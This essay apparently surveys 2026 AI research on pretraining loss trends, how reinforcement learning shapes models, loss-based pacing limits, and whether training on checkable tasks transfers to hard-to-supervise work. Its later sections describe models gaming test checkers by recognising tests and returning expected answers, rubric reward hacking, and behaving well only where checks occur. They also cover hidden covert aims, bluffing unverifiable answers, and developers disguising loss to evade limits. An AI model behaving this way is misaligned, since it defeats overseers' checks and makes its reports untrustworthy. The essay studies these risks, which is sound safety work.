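Pretraining has recently started to matter more again. Two days after Pachocki released OpenAI's figures, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published an analysis of them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two joined straight lines to pretraining loss against release date, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

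Steady growth in computing power shouldn't produce such a bend. Under the usual scaling laws, loss approaches a floor, and each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fixed share of the remaining gap. If the loss is 0.50 above the floor and each tenfold increase removes a fifth of the gap, the first increase lowers the loss by 0.10, the second by 0.08 and the third by 0.064. Progress should therefore slow unless computing power grows faster and faster or the methods improve.

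AI might be improving the methods. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. If something like that has already begun, the recent slope could continue or steepen.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more mundane explanation and calls it the null hypothesis to beat. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. In around March 2026 it finished a model, code-named Spud, that its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had a backlog of ideas and unused computing power, and it could apply both in a few large runs over the following five or six months. On this account, the bend is mostly a company catching up after a delay, with ordinary human research behind it. The slope should then ease once the backlog runs out.

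This explanation fits the shape of the data well. The horizontal axis shows each model's release date, and several models with different names and dates had almost the same loss, perhaps because they shared a base model or used closely related ones. If a company keeps releasing products on old base models, the line will be flat and then steep when it replaces them. But AI could also have helped the company catch up, and the two explanations differ only in what they predict will happen next.

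The measurements may also be part of the explanation. According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Oxford researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. The blog doubts this, though it notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. It also mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to use fewer tokens for the same text, which raises the loss per token. An uncorrected change would therefore hide some early progress and make the first line too flat, but it wouldn't explain why the second line is so steep.

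The choice of test text could explain some of that. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include. A developer that shifts its training mix towards code will see its loss on code fall faster than its loss on everything else. OpenAI's record doesn't show whether its models have become better at predicting text in general or better at predicting software. OpenAI could settle this at very little cost by measuring the same models on several kinds of text.

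Forecasters can extend a reliable trend in loss to estimate next year's loss, but it is harder to predict what a model with that loss will be able to do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

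A smooth average can hide sudden changes in its parts. According to 张, Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, compared this to phase transitions in physics. Training may raise a model's success rate on a single task from 0.5% to 90% rather abruptly, but the average over dozens of tasks that jump at different times looks like steady progress. That average is easy to extrapolate but nearly useless for guessing which task will jump next.

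### Forecasts from reinforcement learning itself

Forecasters can also measure the reinforcement learning directly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time on this. They found that a stable run follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R(C) is the success rate on held-out problems after the run has used an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling the rate approaches, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the rate rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the early part of a run and used it to predict the rest. The prediction held for a run of 100,000 processor-hours.

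The formula separates how fast a recipe improves from how much it can improve. In the made-up example below, both recipes start at 20% with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its gain after 500 hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% but takes 2,000 hours to reach half its gain.

| Processor-hours | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 35% | 28% |
| 2,000 | 44% | 40% |
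| 8,000 | 48% | 52% |
| 32,000 | 50% | 58% |

A developer who compared the recipes at 2,000 hours would pick the worse one. Khatri and colleagues warn that this happens with real methods.

A curve with a ceiling doesn't by itself confirm the sharpening hypothesis, because the ceiling depends on the whole training recipe and only partly on the base model. A larger base model raised the ceiling, but so did computing the network's final layer at higher numerical precision, which lifted A from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same base model. A bound set by pretraining can't depend on the precision used in later training, so at least the 0.52 ceiling was not such a bound. An expansion run could also level off once it had exhausted its training problems. The fitted curve helps in deciding whether to continue a run, but it applies to problems like those in training and can't be used to forecast what a new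 base model or a new set of tasks would add.

Ord tried a broader forecast in October 2025. Judging from charts OpenAI had published for its o-series models, a hundredfold increase in the computing used to answer questions raised scores on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in the computing used for reinforcement learning raised them only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take a 10,000-fold increase. For the S-curve starting at zero with a ceiling of 100%, this corresponds to a B of about 0.3. If B were 1, a 16-fold increase would be enough.

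Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining as the last, and earlier estimates equated such a step with about 1,000 times as much computing at the time of answering. Reinforcement learning needed twice as many factors of ten as answering did for the same gain, so matching one step would take about a million times as much of it. Early increases of that size were feasible because developers had started from almost nothing. By 2025, at least one company reported using about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, which made another millionfold increase infeasible. With pretraining stalled as well, Ord concluded that developers may have lost the ability to turn more computing into more intelligence.

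In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord uses information theory to suggest a reason for the poor returns. Late in pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits of information. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, a whole attempt gives at most 1 bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, it gives about 0.08 bits. Pretraining therefore provides at least 30,000 times as much information per token if an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, and at least 3 million times as much if it takes a million.

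Ord called these upper limits. A developer can give partial credit, a model may not absorb all the information that pretraining offers, and much of that information is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. According to 张, Millidge takes the last point further and argues that imitating worked solutions forces a model to match every token, which buries the useful signal in noise, while the single bit from reinforcement learning concerns exactly what matters. Millidge therefore explains why reinforcement learning has worked better than most people expected with the same fact that led Ord to expect poor returns.

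Ord's forecast had mixed results over the following year. OpenAI's loss record later confirmed that pretraining had nearly stalled, which few outsiders could have shown at the time. But the stall ended within months, which removed the main reason for thinking that more computing would no longer help much. The estimate for reinforcement learning alone is harder to check. It assumes fixed methods, but Khatri and colleagues found that better methods change both how fast performance improves and how high it can go. Developers also keep secret how much computing they now use for reinforcement learning. And because improved base models make each round of it more productive, nobody can infer its separate returns from the finished models of 2026.

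Ord also predicted that gains would become deeper and narrower, concentrated in the areas developers choose to train. The year's mathematical results fit the prediction of deeper gains, since they came in a field with reliable checkers. Whether the gains stayed narrow depends on how well training in such fields carries over to other work.

Researchers who train models broadly agree that training can improve a single base model only so far. Millidge said in the September discussion that a base model eventually saturates if developers keep training it, and that this is why they go back and train a new one. O'Neill added that reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters very little, which protects its general abilities but limits how much new knowledge the training can add. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, pointed to a loss of diversity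 in models trained this way, which keep returning to the same themes and character names in their stories.

All of this supports sharpening more than expansion, though saturation alone doesn't decide between them. It also gives little reason to hope for a pause. The three expect models to be replaced more and more often, from every three months to every week and eventually every hour. If they are right, the saturation point of any one base model will matter less and less, and the forecast will depend on how quickly developers can produce better ones.

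### What a limit on loss would limit

The dispute now matters in practice because Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. Pachocki's case depends on the claim that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through progress in compression, meaning lower loss.

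In the range that Pachocki singles out, 0.68 to 0.70, a model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 50%. Getting from o3's 0.902 to 0.70 would take about nine years at the pace before 2026, but less than a year and a half at the newer pace.

If the practical version of the sharpening hypothesis holds, such a limit would eventually cap capability, but only after developers had extracted whatever the permitted base models could do. If reinforcement learning can give a model abilities that its base model lacks, the limit would not impose even this delayed cap. In the table of OpenAI's models, o1 and o3 made their gains without any meaningful fall in loss, which suggests that the delay could be long.

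Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) that planned laws in several countries assumed larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning methods instead. A limit on pretraining loss, unlike a limit on computing, would also catch progress from better algorithms, but both miss progress made after pretraining.

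Kaplan regards loss as an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. As oaoage summarises them, loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it by changing how they train or how they format the test, and a limit would push development towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous route. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning applies whether it uncovers old abilities or builds new ones, because a developer who can't improve the base model has a strong incentive to do more reinforcement learning on the existing one.

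Mid-training makes it unclear where pretraining ends. Kaplan defines loss as a property of the raw pretrained model, so a developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit, record the loss, and then continue training on synthetic reasoning under another name. Any agreement would have to specify when to measure the loss.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover raise a more basic doubt in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build smarter systems despite a limit on pretraining perplexity. Sharpening would be enough to produce such a researcher if today's base models can take every step of AI research often enough for training to find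 and reinforce it.

Larsen and colleagues also show how easily a developer could cheat. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite loss on any text containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable. More subtly, a model could give a token that makes up 1% of the text only a one-in-a-million chance each time. This would raise its loss by about 0.13, enough to hide roughly six years of progress at the old pace. They suggest that auditors could read the training code and briefly retrain the model to bring out any hidden capability. Some cases would be harder to judge, such as when a company changes its tokenizer or training objective for reasons that might be legitimate.

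Under a limit, companies would also keep finding better algorithms that they couldn't yet use, and capability could jump if one company broke the agreement or someone stole the algorithms. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers caps on computing for this reason and because Pachocki's proposal might leave later training entirely unrestricted.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as it stands. They expect it to slow development somewhat, and they think a working agreement on one measure would make it easier to add others, starting with a restriction on new pretraining algorithms. Anthropic plans to track AI's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it is speeding up AI research.

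## What each reading implies for trust in hard-to-supervise work

Even a perfect forecast of a model's abilities wouldn't show whether people can rely on it for work they can't check. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei explained the hope that training on checkable tasks will also help with such work.

Amodei compared today's reinforcement learning with pretraining in the late 2010s. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text, which he remembers as fan fiction, and getting better at that text didn't help it much with other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, such a model could continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is now making the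 same change. It started with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is spreading to many other tasks, and he expects it to generalise more as the range grows. He said skills already carry over substantially from tasks a checker can verify to tasks it can't. He had a little doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

Amodei was talking about ability, but trust also depends on conduct, and a model could gain the ability without the conduct. A trustworthy model reports its failures and works as carefully on the parts of a job that nobody will inspect as on the rest.

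The comparison with GPT-2 also leaves out a difference in measurement. Researchers knew that GPT-1 generalised poorly because they could test it on other kinds of text and check its predictions against the actual next word, whereas hard-to-supervise tasks don't come with a right answer to check against.

### If training only selects

On the sharpening reading, trustworthy conduct must already be reasonably likely in the base model, and there is some reason to think it is. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Human writing contains many careful engineers and honest accountants for training to draw on. Marks and colleagues also recommend adding good AI characters to the training text, which would make decent conduct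 more likely from the start.

But human writing also contains plenty of people who cut corners. Suppose a base model approaches coding problems with one of two dispositions. In 99% of its attempts it works honestly, and in 1% it games the checker, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Honest attempts pass 70% of the time. Gaming attempts pass 75% of the time, because on one problem in twenty a flaw in the tests lets a trick through where honest work fails. Each round of training multiplies each disposition's share by its pass rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. After n rounds,

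odds of gaming to honesty = (1/99) × (0.75/0.70)^n.

| Rounds | Share of attempts that game the checker | Pass rate the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 70.1% |
| 50 | 24% | 71.2% |
| 67 | 51% | 72.5% |
| 100 | 91% | 74.5% |
| 150 | 99.7% | 75.0% |

After 100 rounds, gaming attempts outnumber honest ones by about 10 to 1, although the model has learned no new ability. The developer sees the score rise by more than four points and could easily mistake this for ordinary progress, but the share of attempts that are both honest and successful has fallen from 69% to 6%. Starting with fewer gaming attempts only delays this shift. If they made up one in a million at first, they would become as common as honest attempts after about 200 rounds instead of 67, provided that training sampled any of them.

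In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens. They define J as the rate at which a checker passes good responses minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. If J is positive, the checker's mistakes slow learning but don't change where it ends up, whereas if J is negative, bad responses take over. If honest attempts count as the good responses, J in the example is 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05. To test the prediction, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python while corrupting the checker's verdicts by varying amounts. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

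The number of rounds in the example is only illustrative, because in Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO, a rare kind of response becomes more common much more slowly at first than under simple reweighting. Their basic model also gives all bad responses the same pass rate, which may be too optimistic. A checker could reject nearly every ordinary wrong answer and still have one flaw that lets a particular trick pass almost every time. Under simple reweighting, the approach with the highest pass rate eventually dominates, so a checker's low average error rate offers little protection.

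A worse case for hard-to-supervise work is a disposition that is careful wherever a checker will look and careless everywhere else. It passes checkable tasks exactly as often as an honest disposition does, so training on these tasks never changes the ratio between the two. If the base model has this disposition in 5% of its attempts, training on checkable tasks won't remove it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues more generally that identical behaviour in training can come from different motives, which may lead to radically different behaviour once the model is in use.

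The best reply to this worry is that training can't reward what it never samples. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which the later piece clarifies, describes reinforcement learning as strengthening whatever motives lead to reward, starting from the tendencies that pretraining left. If the reward is flawed, the motives that developers intended don't earn the most reward. But the essay notes that many current models probably finish training without ever trying various exploits that the reward would favour, so their behaviour stays closer to that of the pretrained model. This reply doesn't cover an exploit that appears in 1% of attempts, because training can sample and reward it.

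Developers can also change the pass rates by repairing the tests or by using inoculation prompting, which means changing the instructions to permit whatever the tests reward. If the instructions in the example allowed the trick, a model that follows instructions could use it too. Both dispositions would then pass 75% of the time, and the odds would stay at 99 to 1 in favour of honesty. Inoculation prompting doesn't improve the resulting code, but it stops training from favouring disobedience.

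How long pretraining's influence lasts is uncertain. The behavioural selection essay predicts that imitation of human text will matter less as developers optimise models harder, and *The Persona Selection Model* leaves open whether models stay as person-like as reinforcement learning grows. Amodei's hope depends on much more reinforcement learning, which would also weaken pretraining's influence, the main source of reassurance on the sharpening reading.

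### If training builds something new

On the expansion reading, pretraining offers less assurance. A strategy pieced together from human writing probably resembles something a person might do, so a reviewer has some chance of recognising it. But a strategy that developed over thousands of rounds of reward only has to be good at passing the checker. It may also be considerate or easy to follow, though reward selects for those qualities only if the checker tests for them.

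A model's abilities could therefore improve faster than its judgement. Suppose a developer trains a model to run long software projects and scores only whether the finished program works. The model may learn new ways to plan and divide up the work, but it gets no practice in deciding when to stop and ask its user, or in judging whether the program was worth writing. If people then ask it to assess evidence about the safety of another AI system, it could design experiments too elaborate for them to follow without being any better at judging which results matter.

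*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* takes this line of thought to its extreme (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It imagines AI systems in a sealed box, making the kind of open-ended progress that took human civilisation centuries. Over that time, it argues, the influence of pretraining would be "diluted away", until selection by consequences explained everything the systems did. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that today's language models get most of their competence from imitating people, while the brain-like AI it expects later would get all of its competence from reinforcement learning. If so, good conduct in today's models is weak evidence of how those later systems would behave. However, the first essay doubts that language models are suited to the open-ended work it imagines, so its argument applies to present training only to the extent that this training is wearing away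 what pretraining supplied.

Defenders of current methods reply that a model can learn new ways of solving problems without acquiring new goals. A model that learns a better way to search for proofs also learns to apply it to whichever problem the user sets, and developers can alternate this training with training in good conduct. Expansion might also supply a kind of judgement that the base model lacks, which sharpening can't do, if there is a checkable task that exercises that judgement. For example, developers could have a model forecast the results of experiments before anyone runs them, then score the forecasts.

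Adding more varied tasks, as Amodei proposes, could help or hurt. Variety makes a model more likely to learn a general tendency, which can earn reward on every kind of test, instead of a trick that works on only one. Trying to do what the user wants is a general tendency, but so is working out what the checker rewards. A comment on *Physics of RL* notes that training across diverse environments might favour reward-seeking for this reason, if what the model learns in one environment carries over to others. Both tendencies lead to the same actions when checkers are accurate, but flawed checkers favour reward-seeking.

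### The true task and the training proxy

Both readings leave it uncertain whether good performance on checkable tasks will carry over to hard-to-supervise work, and Bowkis and colleagues explain why finding out is so hard. They distinguish the true task, which is the work people actually want done, from a training proxy, which is a related task that is easier to train on. In their example, the true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, which nobody can score reliably. A training proxy for it could be predicting the results of existing honesty tests.

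The proxy looks promising because predicting the results well may require a detailed understanding of what drives other models' behaviour, and that understanding should help a model design experiments. But the proxy is no better than the honesty tests it relies on, which only record how models behave in those tests. If some models behave well under test and badly elsewhere, a model could predict every result correctly and still have no idea how to design a test that would catch them.

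A developer who needs a proxy can't reliably score the model's work on the true task, and so can't reliably check whether training on the proxy improved that work. Suppose two models are trained on different proxies and each scores 95% on its own, but one designs sound experiments while the other designs experiments that only look sound. The developer can't tell the models apart by their proxy scores, and neither can reviewers who miss the same flaws as the proxies.

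A model must also still perform well when it moves from training to real use. Bowkis and colleagues consider this less worrying, because developers can keep training the model on data from that use.

They also answer Amodei directly. Models already do well at some work without exact criteria, such as writing, and Bowkis and colleagues think training on that work explains the good writing better than transfer from checkable tasks does. People can judge writing fairly reliably, and developers train models on those judgements or on a model's critique of its own work. Amodei could still be right, since skills may have carried over elsewhere, but the reply removes the most familiar example of transfer.

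Training directly on human verdicts wouldn't solve the problem either. If reviewers systematically prefer a certain kind of mistake, training will make it more common, just as the flawed tests did with gaming. The errors that remain will be mostly those that reviewers miss. Models may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. For instance, an agent testing another model might name a file scheming_test.py, which could alert that model to the test. Such mistakes seem more likely if training builds methods that people have never used. All of these errors can occur without a model deliberately deceiving anyone.

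In many sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety can't rely on this, because a wrong assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. They see two possible ways to address this problem.

One approach is to understand generalisation well enough to predict, from theory and experiment, which proxies will work. Another is to get better at judging the true task, which would let people test a proxy. Scalable oversight methods help people judge work beyond their unaided ability, for example by splitting it into smaller questions or having two AI systems debate it. An open problem with these methods is that some of the smaller questions still need difficult judgement, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another.

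The answers are also hard to combine when they share assumptions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new system has covert aims of its own, and ten studies each produce a reassuring result that is twice as likely if it doesn't. If the studies are independent, the chance that the system has covert aims falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, in which case a system with covert aims would produce these results as readily as one without them. The chance that the system has covert aims is then about 9%. Treating the studies as independent would therefore understate the risk by a factor of more than ninety, even if each study were sound on its own terms.

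Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on tasks where somebody knows the answer. Researchers could ask non-experts to supervise work that an expert can grade, or give a model a research problem that people solved after its training data ended. Such experiments could expose bad proxies, and researchers have begun to measure this kind of transfer. But because somebody can check every task used this way, researchers would still have to infer whether the results hold for tasks that nobody can check.

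### Judging the process instead of the output

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful about making that inference. He points out that people often judge work partly by the process that produced it. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still judge it partly by its authors' reputations and the peer review. A manager's code review may catch innocent mistakes but miss bugs an employee has hidden on purpose. If the manager has good reason to believe the employee isn't hiding any, the review may be enough.

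With AI, judging the process largely means predicting how a model will generalise from work people can check to work they can't. In Carlsmith's example, researchers have physics problems at three levels of difficulty and can grade levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They train a model only on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence about how it will do on level 3.

This is a reasonable way to study ability, but it could go wrong differently under each reading. On the sharpening reading, success at level 2 shows that the base model already had some chance of solving those problems, but its chance at level 3 could be far smaller. On the expansion reading, training may have built a method that works at all three levels, or one that fails just past level 2. In either case, a steady result across many levels would be better evidence than a single step.

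Conduct is harder to study this way. A model that is careful only where it expects a check could do well at level 2 just because it can tell that researchers can grade its work there. The test would be informative about level 3 only if the model couldn't tell that researchers can grade one level and not the other. Carlsmith accepts that the method fails if an AI system manipulates the evidence about how it will generalise. Tools for examining a model's internals could help, even if they only ruled out some kinds of deception.

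Carlsmith would start with the parts of safety research that experiments or formal proofs can check. AI systems could do much of that work, including studies of generalisation and oversight, and the results would help people decide how far to trust AI with the rest. Commercial incentives are also a reason for optimism, because companies want to automate product design and medical research, which are hard to evaluate too, and so have reason to solve some of the same problems.

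But that incentive may take effect too late. Carlsmith worries that developers will train on precise metrics until general abilities carry over well enough to everything else, which is close to what Amodei hopes for. That transfer might require much more powerful systems, which would be more dangerous to trust because of the greater risk that they work against their developers on purpose.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that things like revenue or chip production can ultimately measure progress in capability, but only fallible human judgement can measure alignment, meaning whether a system pursues the aims people intend. If so, on both readings, AI research that makes systems more capable may be easier to automate than research that makes them safe.

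### Whether to avoid reinforcement learning

Some people conclude that developers should avoid using reinforcement learning to make models more capable. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post from December 2024, argues that training a model only to imitate human text does little to push it beyond human level, and nothing to push it toward strategic deception, because it doesn't train the model to plan ahead. Rewarding a model for solving hard problems encourages planning and removes human level as a natural stopping point. It also makes the model's written reasoning less trustworthy, because training rewards whatever text leads to the right answer, even if that text doesn't reflect how the model got there.

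A commenter on the post took almost the opposite view. Given two equally capable models, they would prefer the one with the weaker text generator and more reinforcement learning, because more of its reasoning would appear in words that people can read and monitor. Another commenter objected that the written reasoning shows only part of what happens inside the network. The first replied that unfaithful reasoning is easier to deal with than interpreting a huge network directly.

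The dispute was partly about what to hold constant. The commenter agreed that adding reinforcement learning to a particular model probably makes it riskier, but was comparing different models of equal capability. The post's author replied that this was the wrong comparison to start with, because the first priority should be to stay below a dangerous level of capability.

If the sharpening hypothesis is right and reinforcement learning mostly draws out what a base model can already do, avoiding reinforcement learning provides less safety than the post suggests, because anyone with access to a strong base model could bring out its dangerous abilities with fairly modest training. If reinforcement learning instead builds new abilities, avoiding it does withhold them. The hypothesis also affects the commenter's argument, but the commenter's preference depends more on whether the reasoning stays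 readable, and heavy training on final answers may make it less so.

A third position is that the question has no bearing on alignment, because whether some abilities require reinforcement learning is a matter of capability, and a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one could both have those abilities. The example of the two dispositions partly supports this. Training favored gaming because it passed more often, and the calculation would have been the same if training had also taught the model something new.

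The answer still affects which remedies are available. If very capable AI requires reinforcement learning, avoiding reinforcement learning for safety means not building such AI. If it only selects among behaviours a model already has, developers might get the same result by labelling many attempts as good or bad, training a model to predict the attempts together with their labels, and then asking it for good ones. Supporters like this approach because people can inspect the data before training. But it needs examples of good work, which may not exist for a new kind of project. In hard-to-supervise work, the labels would also contain the same human errors as the rewards they replaced.

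## Experiments on transfer from checkable to hard-to-supervise tasks

Researchers can test Amodei's hope of transfer only indirectly. Most experiments use substitutes for hard-to-supervise work, such as chat requests that another language model grades, or problems whose answers the researchers know but withhold during training.

### Ability on open-ended tasks

Studies of transfer usually change both the training problems and the source of reward at the same time. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied them separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter base model several times, always with the same algorithm and about 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from a mixture of subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a checker that compared the final answer with a known one, or from a reward model,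 a network trained on human preferences to score the whole response without a reference answer.

The first two tests in the table have checkable answers. In the last two, a language model compares open-ended answers with those of another system.

| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended) | Arena-Hard (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
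| Mathematics, checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mixed subjects, checker | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Mixed subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

On mathematics, the model trained on chat scored nearly as well as the one trained with a checker, although it received no feedback on whether its mathematical answers were right. It fell behind only on the hardest contest problems, from AIME, where it scored 11.7% against the checker-trained model's 14.3%.

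Transfer in the other direction, from mathematics to chat, was weaker but still substantial. Training with a checker on mathematics produced 71% of chat training's gain on Arena-Hard and 45% of its gain on AlpacaEval. More training of this kind doesn't seem to close the gap. General-Reasoner, which other researchers trained with a checker on 46 times as many mixed-subject prompts, scored only 30.3% and 65.0% on the two open-ended tests. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in a model twice as large.

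This supports part of Amodei's hope, since skills carried over from checkable work. But a checker that scores only the final answer can't reward anything else that makes a response good. Switching from the checker to the reward model barely mattered on mathematics prompts, where good responses differ little beyond the answer, but mattered much more on the mixed subjects.

Some of the results look like sharpening. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4%, well over half of the full gain, and so few prompts seem unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics. On 90 AIME problems, the trained models that Yin and colleagues compared stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts up to 32. This is weak evidence against sharpening, because in many of the earlier cases where a base model overtook a trained one, it did so only after more than 32 attempts.

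The experiments did not include this comparison for the open-ended tests. A researcher could generate several hundred responses from the base model to each request and have the judge pick the best. If the best ones matched the trained model's usual responses, training would mostly have made the base model's good answers more common.

### Why a judge is only a stand-in

Scores depend heavily on the choice of judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced their judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score dropped from 61.2% to 21.9%, and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9% to 8.9%. The chat-trained model stayed ahead, so the ranking looks fairly reliable, but the scores are a poor measure of how good the answers are.

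Judges who agree may all be making the same mistake. If people prefer a confident wrong explanation to a hesitant right one, a reward model trained on their preferences will reward confidence, and judges with the same preference will report an improvement. Most chat requests don't have this problem, since people can usually tell whether an email reads well or a recipe makes sense.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies training in medicine and science, with a language model grading answers against a list of criteria. Training against a weak grader produced large gains in reward that disappeared under stronger graders. The trained model had learned, for instance, to satisfy half of a two-part criterion and get credit for both halves. Stronger graders reduced the problem but didn't remove it, and they couldn't help when the criteria left out an important kind of failure.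 The researchers could detect these problems because they had a stronger grader to compare with, which they wouldn't have for a truly hard-to-supervise task.

An older approach is to withhold good supervision on purpose. In 2023, OpenAI researchers studied weak-to-strong generalisation by training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model, coming close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks, but it gained less at predicting which chat answers people prefer. Studies of easy-to-hard generalisation in 2024 found that models supervised only on easy problems often did well on harder ones.

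The usual explanation for the 2023 result is that the strong model could already do the task and the weak labels mainly indicated which task to do, which is close to the sharpening reading. If so, the method should work less well when the strong model doesn't already have the ability, or when its teacher's mistakes are regular enough for it to learn.

### Training on a model's own confidence

More recent work removes the outside supervisor. In one method, majority voting, the model answers a problem many times and training rewards the most common answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) shows why this works only up to a point.

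As with a checker, each ideal update multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by exp(1/β), but the rewarded answer is now the most common one instead of the correct one. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. With β = 1, five rounds raise the wrong answer to 99% and reduce the right one to 0.5%. If the right answer had started at 40% and the wrong one at 30%, the same five rounds would make the model almost always right. He et al. prove that this process, which is sharpening in the narrow sense, leaves the model giving only the answer that was most common at the start, provided that answer stays the most common and each update makes it more likely.

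A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with majority voting as the reward at first did as well as one trained with the true answers, and sometimes better. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Nearly all the runs with different settings, or with four other rewards based on the model's confidence, also got worse eventually. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. One reward led the model to write ever shorter answers, and two led it to repeat itself.

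They also trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, using one of the other confidence rewards. In 22 cases, the copy became surer of its original answer, right or wrong. Yet when they trained on six problems where the most highly rewarded answer was mostly wrong, the model went from wrong to right on two problems it hadn't practised. Becoming more decisive helped on problems where its confidence was already higher for the right answer.

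That result makes it harder to use checkable tasks as a test, because a model can improve on them while becoming more confident in wrong answers on the tasks it is training on. A developer who used this method on hard-to-supervise tasks would see the reward rise throughout, and could look for a collapse only on other, checkable tasks. The model's confidence might stop tracking correctness much earlier on the unchecked tasks.

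He et al. found the method safer on small sets of problems, where the model changes less. For long training, they prefer rewards from outside the model, such as a proof checker or a program's test results. Those rewards don't depend on the model's confidence, but many of them exist only for checkable tasks.

### When checker training teaches a model to bluff

Conduct needs a different kind of evidence. A researcher can test whether training created a habit or amplified an existing one by counting how often the base model already behaved that way. If the model cheated in 2% of attempts before training and in nearly all of them afterwards, selection of existing behavior is enough to explain the change. If no cheating was observed before training, training may have created the habit, though 48 attempts without cheating are still consistent with a true rate of up to 6% (at 95% confidence).

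Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied one such habit, that of making claims a checker can't verify. Suppose a model has to decide whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure. Tests can't confirm the answer "correct", because they can only reveal bugs. If training rewards "correct" whenever the tests find no bug, it also rewards that answer for every faulty function whose bug the tests miss.

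Let b be the payment for the unverified answer, r the payment for a working counterexample, and p the chance that the model's counterexample works. On a faulty program, bluffing earns b every time, while an honest attempt earns pr on average. GRPO reinforces attempts that beat their group's average, so honesty should win when

pr/b > 1.

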